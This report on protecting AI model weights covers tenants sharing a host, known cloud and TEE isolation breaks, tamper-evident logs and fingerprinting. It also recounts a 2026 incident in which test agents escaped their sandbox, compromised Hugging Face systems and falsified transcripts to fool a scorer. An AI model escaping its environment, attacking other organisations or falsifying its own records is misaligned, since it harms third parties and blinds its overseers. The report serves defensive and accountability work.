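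Training across several sites is the hardest case because the sites have to exchange gradients. At 1 megabit per second, one full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 185 days to leave an enclave. The alternative is to carry encrypted drives between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day by courier. They admit that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules, and they ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe enough to relax those rules.

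Their answer to the objection about delay is that companies should start the slow parts now, even if they haven't decided to adopt SL5. These include new chips and also buildings, because an ordinary hall is hard to turn into Red Zone. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also argues that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies would avoid the daily burden until they need the protection, but they would have to pay for the buildings and chips in advance.

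Developers' security still falls far short of what is needed. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below Level 3, but the claim came from two unnamed people and Reuters couldn't verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic itself had acknowledged in August that its measures wouldn't stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, Free Press Journal reported. Level 3 is much easier to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which a company could introduce within six to 12 months.

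Running a finished model at Level 5 may be possible sooner than training one there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites built only for running models, with fixed software and connections that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology, but it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so a working example is still needed to confirm this. It recommends such sites for national security and emergency response because their restrictions make them impractical for most other uses. A could keep a finished model in one, but it would still need somewhere secure to train the next.

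## Does isolation hold on shared machines?

Separate machines for A, B and C would take 50% more accelerators than the pool they share now. Whether the extra accelerators are worth the money depends on how well the cheaper barriers work. Security researchers have tested three of these barriers: the software that keeps a host's tenants apart, the accelerators that tenants share, and TEEs. They have broken each one at least once, and the data they could reach ranged from another tenant's chat to the keys that prove a TEE is genuine.

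### Customers' models as a way in

A model can also be a program, so a host that runs customers' models may let them run their own code on its machines. Pickle, a common file format for models, can contain commands that a machine carries out as soon as it loads the file. In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, signed up as ordinary customers of three AI hosting services and used their ability to run code there to look for a way to reach other customers' files.

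Wiz researchers uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, saved as a Pickle file, to Hugging Face, where developers publish and run models. Hugging Face scans Pickle files and marks the ones it considers dangerous, but it ran them anyway because many customers still used the format. The researchers used their model to obtain credentials for the cluster of machines it ran on. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. A second flaw would have let an attacker overwrite other customers' software packages, because all the packages were kept in one internal store that didn't check who was writing to it.

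Replicate, a similar service, ran each model in a container, which separates a program from others that use the same operating system. A trusted helper program ran beside each model and fetched requests from a central queue. The model and the helper shared a network connection, and their traffic was unencrypted, so a malicious model could listen in and send commands to the queue. In *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz describes using this access to intercept a request from a second account of its own and change the answer. The queue held every customer's prompts and answers, and an attacker could also have queried customers' private models. Wiz didn't report copying any weights.

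Replicate's engineers had known that they needed to encrypt this traffic, but they postponed the work because they expected the isolation between containers to give them more time. They had missed that the model and its helper shared a network, as staff posting as nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explained in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (2024).

The researchers got furthest at SAP AI Core, a service of the German software company SAP. In *SAPwned*, Wiz describes how they started with a basic customer account, got past one network barrier and found that several internal services required no password. One of these let them become administrators of the whole cluster. They could then have read or altered other customers' models, training data and code, and read the passwords customers had stored there for accounts at other companies, such as AWS. If H made the same mistakes,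 a break-in there could spread to A's files at a different host.

### One component, many hosts

Hosts also share weaknesses because they use the same software. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to accelerators, and Wiz says many accelerator services at all the major cloud providers depend on it. In 2024, Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container reach the files of the machine it was running on.

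Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, broke out of isolation at two live services. At Replicate, they found the password to the central database of prompts and answers. At DigitalOcean, a cloud company, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines and could use them to reach models, source code and customers' secrets.

NVIDIA fixed that flaw, but Wiz reported another in May 2025. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attacker could use a three-line container description to take full control of the machine, including any other customers' models on it. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale. Wiz advises hosts never to rely on containers alone. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because each tenant has its own operating system, so an intruder who breaks out of the container must still break out of the virtual machine.

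### An upload that went to the wrong company

The most recent case, involving Google's Vertex AI, exposed the weights themselves. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes the flaw, which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported to Google in March 2026. When a customer uploaded a model without saying where to store it, Google's software generated a storage name from the customer's project name and region. It checked whether a storage area with that name existed, but not who owned it.

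An outsider could therefore register the name first, receive the customer's model, and replace the file with a malicious one before Google's system read it. In Unit 42's test, the replacement took about 1.4 seconds and Google's system read the file a second later. When the customer deployed the model, the outsider's code ran inside Google's infrastructure. The attack worked only if the customer had not yet used the default storage area in that region.

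From there, Unit 42 could read the storage of other models in the same Google-managed project, including one with a full set of trained weights. The team did all of this in its own test environment, so it doesn't show that an outsider could have gone on to read a third company's weights. But the first step, receiving the uploaded model, worked from one customer's account to another's.

A could have made the outsider's copy useless by encrypting its weights before the upload and keeping the key elsewhere. A could also have had the program that loads the model compare the file's hash with the one A recorded, and the program would have rejected the replacement.

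### Leftovers in a shared accelerator

B doesn't need to break into H's software if the accelerator fails to separate its users. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports such a flaw in graphics processors from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Programs on these chips store intermediate results in a small, fast memory. The chips didn't clear this memory between programs, so any other program on the same chip could read what was left.

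The two researchers, from the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated this with a language model of 7 billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming graphics card. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that each question to the model leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the answer almost exactly. The attacker only had to run a program on the same chip, without special privileges.

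The demonstration recovered answers, not weights. Such a model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the leak from one question is only about 1% of its size. Many affected devices still had no patch when the researchers published the flaw, according to SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via LeftoverLocals*. NVIDIA's chips were not listed as affected, and a result from a gaming card is weak evidence about data-centre accelerators.

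Tenants on one chip could also damage each other's data or observe each other's activity. A program that reads one row of memory cells very rapidly can flip bits in the next row. B could use this to damage C's model, but not to copy it. When two tenants share a cache or a data link, each can also time its own requests to detect when the other is busy. That could reveal when C is training and perhaps roughly how large its model is. A competitor might value this information, but it is worth far less than the weights.

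### Reading the memory of a TEE

A TEE should protect A's weights from many of these break-ins, because its memory is encrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack on that encryption, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed in October 2025. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. They made it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

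The device records only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always looks the same. Suppose a program reads a secret key digit by digit and, for each digit, writes "yes" or "no" to the same place in memory. An observer sees two patterns of apparent noise, P and Q, in the order P, Q, Q, P. Once the observer knows which pattern means "yes", they can read the key from the order. The real attack has to distinguish more than two patterns, but it exploits the same weakness and needed only a single signature by the processor to recover the key.

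Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used stronger encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The newer design protects up to a terabyte. Its encryption is weaker partly because TEEs need that much memory to be useful for large models.

With the device, Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestations, even though the machine's software was fully up to date. They could then sign any report and have it accepted as genuine. To pass NVIDIA's check as well, they presented a report from an accelerator in a different computer. This let them run a language-model application without a TEE while it appeared to be fully protected.

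The attack didn't copy any weights, but it would defeat the key release described earlier. H would need to extract the secret from only one processor. H could then use it to forge a report containing the measurement of A's approved program and H's own public key. A's key service would find a valid signature and the right measurement and send H the key to the weights. The service would also record that it released the key to the approved program, even though that program was never running.

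Chuang and colleagues also showed that protecting the attestation secret wouldn't be enough. They attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key in TEEs. They read a different private key directly from one machine's memory and used it to get the master key. A would have a similar problem if it sent the same weights key to 64 machines, because the weights would be only as safe as the least well guarded machine. An earlier attack from 2024, HyperTheft, extracted model weights themselves by observing encrypted memory.

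AMD's processors have the same weakness. AMD added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but the feature can't hide data from a device attached to the memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

### What the chip makers replied

AMD has no plans for a fix. It says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside what its TEE is meant to stop. Intel took the same position in its own notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. CyberInsider reported that NVIDIA acknowledged the findings.

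Two related attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory, which for Intel meant third-generation Xeon machines. TEE.fail extended the problem to newer memory, and so to Intel's fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. Hosts therefore can't rely on replacing old machines to remove the weakness.

The chip makers had already stated this limit, but many buyers hadn't understood it. HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero, said in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that customers struggle to know what they get when they buy confidential computing. He thought anyone who expected TEEs to provide private computing in an untrusted data centre should change their mind.

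### What whole machines would have stopped

A host that shares accelerators can still give each tenant whole machines, as H might do for B's 512-accelerator job. This is much cheaper than a separate site, so the third column shows whether using whole machines would have prevented each attack. These answers are inferences from how the attacks worked.

| Finding | What an attacker could reach | Would whole machines have stopped it? | Fixed? |
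|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Other customers' models | Probably not | Yes |
| Replicate, 2024 | Prompts, answers and use of private models | No | Yes |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Models, data and passwords | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2024 and 2025 | Everything on the machine, and sometimes the cluster | Only in part | Yes |
| Vertex AI, 2026 | Weights during upload | No | Yes, once customers update |
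| LeftoverLocals, 2024 | Answers | Yes | Not on every device at first |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Attestation keys, and through them the keys to weights | No | No |

LeftoverLocals is the only case here in which giving each tenant a whole machine would clearly have stopped the attack. A whole machine protects a tenant from neighbours on the same chip or operating system, but most of the attackers went through something that all the tenants shared for convenience, such as a queue, a store of software or an administrator's credentials. At DigitalOcean, a machine with only one tenant would still have held credentials for hundreds of others.

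H could reduce this risk by giving each developer separate credentials, storage and management software, so that nothing on B's machines gives access to anything of A's. The more of these H separates, the closer it comes to running three small data centres, and the less it saves by sharing.

### Patches, guards and missing thefts

Hosts have good answers to much of this evidence. They fixed the software flaws, generally before the researchers published them. Replicate removed the dangerous permissions within 24 hours of speaking with Wiz, although that was just over two weeks after the first report. Replicate found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Wiz stated that SAP's customers lost no data. Unit 42 saw no use of the Vertex AI flaw by criminals, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). The Hacker News (2025) found no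 evidence of real attacks with TEE.fail.

Fixes can take a while, though. These are the times between the first report and the last fix:

| Flaw | Reported | Fully fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP AI Core | 25 January 2024 | 15 May 2024 | 111 |
| Container Toolkit, second flaw | 17 May 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 59 |
| Vertex AI | 5 March 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 41 |

SAP took longest partly because Wiz found two ways around its first patch. The dates leave out the time before anyone reported the flaw, when a spy who had found it could have used it freely.

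Patches also haven't stopped similar flaws from turning up. The Container Toolkit needed a second urgent fix within a year or so of the first. The Hacker News reported that in February 2026 Google had already fixed another Vertex AI flaw that let one customer run code in another's environment. Hadad used a language model to search Google's code and found that work that once took days went much faster. Such tools should help defenders find flaws before thieves do, but thieves can use them too.

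The lack of known thefts is only partly reassuring. If a thief copies weights and keeps quiet, the owner has no sign of the theft, and the host's logs may be the only evidence. Hosts do suffer intrusions, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 (covered in the next section).

The flaws were real, since the hosts fixed them, but we can't tell from a handful of published successes what fraction of hosts an attacker could break into. Researchers seldom publish their failed attempts. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks also have a commercial interest in reporting successful attacks because they sell cloud security, and Hugging Face started using Wiz's product after the research.

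### When the host is the suspect

Hosts also answer that they guard their buildings. TEE.fail requires an attacker to open a server, attach a device and control the server's operating system. A burglar would have to get past fences, cameras and locked racks to do that, and so would B if it rents machines only over the network. If A trusts the host, a well-guarded building is a reasonable defense against a physical attack.

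This doesn't protect A if A distrusts H. H's technicians open servers every day and H installs the operating system, so the steps a burglar would find hardest are routine for H. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Even 15 minutes would fit into an ordinary repair. The device costs $1,000, which wouldn't deter a company that could use it to obtain a competitor's best model.

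A wanted the TEE so that it wouldn't have to trust H, but the manufacturers assume that H keeps attackers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues advise users of TEEs to "ensure they trust their cloud".

The guards don't even protect A against every outsider, because an attacker can extract an attestation secret from their own processor in their own workshop. If A's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can use that secret to forge a report and obtain the key. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but A was relying on encryption to protect the weights even if someone copied them. A can close this gap by releasing the key only to individual processors it has listed, all in buildings it considers safe. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checks of a machine's location.

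Such a list doesn't protect against H, because H's own processors have to be on it. A could buy the servers itself, seal them, film them and require one of its staff to attend every repair. H's role would then be close to that of the landlord in the previous section, and A would lose much of the convenience of renting.

TEEs still give A limited protection against H. Without a TEE, any H administrator with the right permissions could copy A's weights remotely, in secret and perhaps by accident. Copying them from a TEE requires some skill and physical access to the hardware, and may leave scratches, a broken seal or a gap in the camera footage. These requirements and the risk of detection should deter a bored employee or a host with a reputation to lose, but would do much less to deter a host under orders from a government.

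### A test that would settle more

Most of this evidence concerns one component at a time: a queue, a gaming card, a memory module. A, B and C need to know about a whole system, with eight accelerators to a machine, many machines on one network and several tenants coming and going. An independent test could put realistic but worthless weights on such a system and set three teams to steal them:

| Team | What it gets | What it would test |
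|---|---|---|
| Rival tenant | An ordinary account and its own machines | Software, shared networks and clean-up between jobs |
| Host's administrator | Full remote control, but no entry to the building | Whether the TEE hides weights from H's software |
| Host's technician | Time alone with the hardware and a set budget | Physical protection |

The testers would have to publish the failed attempts along with the successful ones, and say how much of the weights each team recovered. If the technician's team succeeded and the other two failed, A would know it could share with B and C, but only at a host it trusts. If the rival tenant succeeded, even a trustworthy host wouldn't be enough.

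A few failed attacks would be only weak evidence that isolation holds. If ten independent teams with the same access all fail, the true chance of a team succeeding could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). It would take about 60 failures to bring that limit below 5%. Teams also learn from each other, and H's software changes every few weeks, so the testers would have to repeat the attacks regularly.

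Intel can't repair the memory encryption in its current processors, so testing new hardware would be more informative about physical attacks than testing those processors further. Useful evidence would be a server processor that encrypts repeated values differently each time, across a terabyte or more of memory, and still doesn't leak secrets when outside researchers attach their own devices to it.

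## Can parties that distrust each other rely on the same access records?

Since the barriers between A, B, C and H can fail, the parties need reliable records of who did what. Normally H would write and keep those records, so it could delete an entry that shows its own administrator opening A's weights. A tenant could lie too. For example, B could run its six-hour job, receive a bill for 3,072 accelerator-hours and claim that H invented the entry. An outsider who sees only H's log can't tell whether B or H is lying.

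*A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) described this stalemate when companies were beginning to move to the cloud. The customer puts its data on machines it can't control, and the provider runs a service without knowing its details. If data then leaks to a competitor, they may struggle to work out which of them caused the leak. Without solid evidence, neither can realistically hold the other responsible.

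### What a record must contain

Suppose C runs the joint model on 3 March with the approval of A and B. The record of that run needs seven items:

| Item | Example | What the parties couldn't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Party | C | Whose account to bill or suspend |
| Person or program | Engineer 41, using a program with a given hash | Whether an employee or an automated job acted |
| Asset | The joint model, identified by its hash | Whether C ran the joint model or its own |
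| Action | Run, without training | Whether C did only what the others had approved |
| Time | 14:02:07 UTC, plus an entry number | Whether the run came before or after the approval |
| Authorisation | Approval 118, signed by A, B and C | Whether C had permission |
| Signature | C's on the request, H's on the receipt | Whether C or H invented the entry |

Shared passwords make the second item useless. In 2026, OpenAI gave many of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) the same credential for an internal store of software, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. A record of that credential being used shows that some agent used the store, but not which one. Every employee and program at H should therefore have a separate key.

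When an agent causes harm, the parties may also want to know why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how an agent's written reasoning can help, citing an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test. But the reasoning of B's agents may also include details of B's research, so B would hesitate to put it in a log that rivals can read.

Both H and B should sign each request, because one signature would protect only one of them. B signs the request, H adds the time and its own signature, and each keeps a copy. If H later loses or deletes the entry, B can produce its copy with H's signature. If B denies ordering the job, H can produce the request with B's signature, although B might still claim that someone stole its key.

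B and H could also disagree about how long the job ran. To limit this, they can sign a running total every ten minutes. If B then refuses to sign the last total, only about 85 accelerator-hours (512 accelerators for ten minutes) are in dispute instead of 3,072.

### A log that exposes changes

Receipts help B only with its own entries. B also needs to know that H hasn't changed the rest of the log, for example to remove a run of the joint model. In the simplest tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If H changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. But to check entry 500 against the latest hash in a log of a million entries, B would have to work through every later entry.

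*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) made such checks much faster with a tree of hashes. The paper assumes that the party keeping the log may be dishonest and that auditors regularly check it. That party has to prove that individual entries are still there and that the current log agrees with earlier versions.

Suppose the log has eight entries. H hashes each entry, then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This turns eight hashes into four, then two, then one, which is the root. H signs the root and sends it to every tenant. To prove that B's entry, number 3, is in the log, H sends B three more hashes:

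1. B combines its own entry's hash with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for entries 3–4.
2. B combines that with the hash for entries 1–2, which gives the hash for entries 1–4.
3. B combines that with the hash for entries 5–8, which should give the root.

If the result matches the signed root, H has included B's entry unchanged. H can't fake the proof, because it can't find two different inputs with the same hash.

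Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs only one more hash. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For about a billion entries, it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

B also has to check that H only adds entries and never changes old ones. B does this with a consistency proof, which connects an old root with a new one. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. H sends B the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. B combines the first two and should get Monday's root. B then combines the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, combines the hash for 1–4 with the result, and should get Tuesday's root. If H had removed entry 2 overnight, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

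In 2009, Crosby and Wallach measured the design handling more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits per second. That is about 150 million entries a day, far more than H needs to record jobs and key releases on 128 machines, though perhaps too few to record every request to a popular model. The design has also worked in practice in Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity (Nordberg, *Auditable logs?*, 2014). The log of attestations in the draft SL5 standard could use the same design.

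However, the design protects only entries made before the log's keeper became dishonest, and that date may be unknown. If H turned dishonest on Tuesday, it can't secretly change Monday's entries, but it may record false ones on Wednesday. Crosby and Wallach also assume that the clients who submit entries are honest, which A, B and C can't assume about each other. If B submits a false entry, the tree will preserve it, though B's signature will identify who submitted it.

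### Outside witnesses

H could also keep two logs, showing A one that omits the run in which an H administrator loaded A's model and showing an auditor the full one. Each log could pass every consistency check, because each is consistent with its own earlier versions.

A and the auditor can catch this by comparing roots. If H has signed two different roots for a log of the same length, the signatures prove that H cheated. But A and the auditor may not talk often, and competitors may not want to talk at all. They can instead rely on witnesses, outside organisations that check that each new root is consistent with the last one they saw and then sign it themselves.

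If there are three witnesses and the tenants accept only roots that at least two have signed, H can get two conflicting roots accepted only if some witness signs both, because any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member. That witness would have to be dishonest, or H would have to steal its key. Each witness does little work, because it needs only the root and the short proof, not the entries. It still learns how long the log is and how fast it grows.

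H also has to publish roots often. If it publishes one an hour, it can rewrite up to an hour of entries before the witnesses see the next root, although a tenant with a signed receipt could still prove that an entry was missing.

### Events that nobody recorded

Witnesses can't detect an access that H never records, such as an administrator copying A's decrypted weights from memory, because every proof will still be correct.

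The parties can make some unrecorded actions impossible by requiring a log entry before the action. For example, A's key service could refuse to release the key to A's weights until H proves that the request is in the log and the witnesses have signed the new root. Nobody could then get the key from the service without leaving a record, but later uses of a released key would still go unrecorded.

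H could also sign an hourly statement that it has recorded all access. The statement could be false, but if A later proves that H left something out, H can't claim that it merely forgot to turn on logging.

To detect actions that bypass the log, the parties need a second source of evidence that H doesn't control. One such source is A's own key service, which receives attestation reports. The parties can also check compute use, because H has a fixed number of accelerators and the tenants sign for the hours they use.

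### Reconciling the accelerator-hours

H's 1,024 accelerators can supply 1,024 × 168 = 172,032 accelerator-hours a week. Suppose the signed records of A, B and C add up to 171,000. The remaining 1,032 hours, or 0.6% of the total, need an explanation. Several very different events could account for all of them:

| Possible explanation | Calculation | How suspicious it is |
|---|---|---|
| H cleans machines between jobs, for 15 minutes each time | 516 times × 8 accelerators × ¼ hour | Not very: about four times per machine |
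| A power failure stops the whole pool | 1,024 accelerators × about 1 hour | Not very: every tenant would notice |
| One machine has no recorded job for more than five days | 8 accelerators × 129 hours | Worth investigating |

The parties can't distinguish these cases from the weekly total, so they should compare the records machine by machine and hour by hour. H's maintenance records may then explain most of the gap. An independent electricity meter could help with the rest, because a busy accelerator uses much more power than an idle one.

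Suppose H can account for 1,000 of the 1,032 accelerator-hours. A model with two terabytes of weights fits on 32 accelerators, so someone could have used the other 32 accelerator-hours to run it for an hour. A serious training run would need far more. Reconciliation is therefore better at detecting secret training than at detecting a few unauthorised questions to the joint model. It is almost useless against copying, because sending weights to a disk takes hardly any accelerator time.

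The numbers can also balance when something is wrong. B could sign for 3,072 hours of training on its private model but use some of them to run the joint model. If A reserved machines and left them idle, H could secretly use them, and A's signed hours would account for the use. H could also hide accelerators from the tenants. One extra machine with eight accelerators would supply 1,344 hours a week that the calculation leaves out. Someone has to count the machines, and for the most valuable jobs the tenants also need attested programs that record which model ran.

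The tenants' records could also add up to more hours than the pool can supply. If they totaled 173,000 hours, at least 968 of those hours would have to be wrong. H may have billed two tenants for the same machine.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

A security incident in July 2026 is a rare public example of attribution between two AI companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had no shared log. OpenAI was testing how well its models, acting as agents, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

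By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and had concluded that an AI agent system was responsible. It didn't know which model the system used or whose model it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

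On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its network. The next day, its security team found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had stored material in this account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in on its systems. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking for help with what it thought was a separate problem.

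These records made the connection:

| Record | Who held it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Files from the Organization 1 account | OpenAI | They contained Hugging Face credentials |
| List of credentials replaced after the break-in | Hugging Face | Two matched the credentials in OpenAI's files |
| Evidence naming the Organization 1 account | Hugging Face | It was the account OpenAI had found |
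| Evidence naming an OpenAI server | Hugging Face | It pointed to OpenAI's internal software store |

The matching credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. But they would be unlikely to also use the same outside account and leave the name of the same OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

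OpenAI volunteered evidence against itself, which helped greatly. If it had kept quiet, the files that completed the match would have stayed with OpenAI. Hugging Face would still have had the server's name and the outside account, but OpenAI could have argued that someone planted them. If B broke into A's systems, B might not volunteer evidence, so A would need a contract or a law that requires B to report incidents and preserve evidence.

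Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its explanation of how it did this. During its response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a third party's machine that they had used, then compared them with its own platform's logs. When the same action appears in both sets of logs, each record supports the other. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, so the true number may be higher.

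OpenAI also had records that could have alerted it sooner. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff connected the activity to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised against stopping it as unnecessary. A second alarm followed on 5 July. OpenAI says the system it has since introduced to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI designed the system after it knew what to look for.

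### When the agent can alter its own record

The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done, because they thought an automated scorer would read it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. At those points in the transcripts, the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another.

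OpenAI's report sounds more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different attempts or different layers of logging, but neither report explains the difference. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't address that claim.

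A hash tree wouldn't have prevented these falsifications, because it would have stored a wrong command the same way as a right one. The parties need a record that the agent can't alter, such as a log from the machine that runs its commands, and they should compare it with the transcript the agent helps to write.

Identifying the agent also doesn't settle who is to blame. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to describing the attack as an AI acting on its own, because people had decided to switch off specific safeguards. A useful record would include both what the agents did and who approved the test and its settings.

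### Who may read what

More detailed records make attribution easier but reveal more to competitors. If C could read B's entries, C would know when B starts a large training run, how many accelerators it uses and when B loads a new model for customers. C could guess B's release date from that. Bedrock's retention settings involve a similar trade-off for prompts.

Security records can also contain passwords and other secrets. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attacker's log with commercial AI models, which refused because the material looked like an attack. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

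OpenAI let outsiders read much more than usual, but it could remove non-public information from their report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its data missed a small part of the relevant activity. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to get complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models themselves.

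A, B and C wouldn't want to give each other that much access. They could agree on these rules before anything goes wrong:

| Reader | Routine access | Extra access in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenant | Its own entries, all entries for the joint model, and the pool's total hours | The parts of a rival's entries that bear on the dispute |
| H | Machines, times and job sizes, which it needs to assign work | Approvals and program hashes for the disputed job |
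| Witnesses | Roots and consistency proofs | Nothing |
| Independent auditor | Each tenant's total hours | Full entries from the period in question, under a duty of confidentiality |

The tree already makes this easier because tenants can check each other's roots without reading each other's entries. For cloud hosts, *Accountable Clouds* proposes a related combination, which would collect possible evidence in advance in a form that preserves privacy but that the parties cannot later deny.

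B can reveal only part of an entry if it hashes each of the entry's seven items separately and then hashes those seven hashes together. Suppose A asks whether B loaded the joint model at 14:02. B can reveal the asset, the action and the time, and give A only the hashes of the other four items. A can then hash the three revealed items, combine all seven hashes, and check that the entry is in the log.

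A plain hash wouldn't hide those four items well. The "party" item, for example, has only three possible values, so A could hash "A", "B" and "C" and see which hash matches. B therefore adds a fresh random number to each item before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it reveals the item. With a 128-bit number, A would have too many possibilities to try.

The tenants can even add up their accelerator-hours without telling each other their individual totals. Suppose A used 60,000 hours, B 70,000 and C 41,000. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts:

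| Tenant | True hours | Adjustments | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | + 9,000 + 2,500 | 71,500 |
| B | 70,000 | − 9,000 + 4,000 | 65,000 |
| C | 41,000 | − 4,000 − 2,500 | 34,500 |
| Total | 171,000 | 0 | 171,000 |

The adjustments cancel out, so everyone gets the correct total. In practice, the random numbers have to come from a much larger range, and the tenants calculate with remainders, as they do when they split a key. A learns only that B and C used 111,000 hours between them. But if A and C share their figures, they can work out B's by subtraction. H also knows everyone's hours because it assigns the machines. An auditor would still have to compare each tenant's unadjusted total with its signed entries, since any of the three could have started with a false number.

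Selective disclosure also lets B reveal only the evidence that suits it. B could reveal ten authorised runs of the joint model and leave out the eleventh. Numbering each party's runs of the joint model would expose the gap, as it does for a log kept inside a TEE, provided the auditor knows the latest number. B can't substitute an altered entry, because the missing entry's hash is already in the log. But B can still refuse to reveal the entry, and A would then need a contract or a court order to compel it.

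## Can a leaked model or key be traced to the party that leaked it?

Suppose a copy of the joint model turns up on a public website. A, B, C and H all deny leaking it, and their access records contain only authorised key releases. The remaining evidence is the fingerprint in the leaked file, if the partners had each recipient's copy marked before handing it out.

One party, the issuer, puts a different fingerprint in each copy and keeps a list of who received which. If a copy leaks, the issuer or an auditor reads its fingerprint and compares it with the list.

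### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

The issuer can put the fingerprint in the weights by shifting some of them slightly up or down, in a pattern that differs from copy to copy. A large model can hold a lot of information this way, and a tracer can read it fairly reliably, but only with access to the leaked weights. If the thief runs the model behind a website and keeps the file private, the partners can only send it queries.

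To make a leaked copy traceable without access to its weights, the issuer can teach each copy its own odd answers to a secret set of inputs, called triggers. For example, A's copy might answer "cat" to a certain image of random noise, while B's might answer "truck". The tracer sends the triggers to the suspicious service and compares its answers with those taught to each copy. This method changes the model's behaviour, so it is more likely to interfere with the model's real work.

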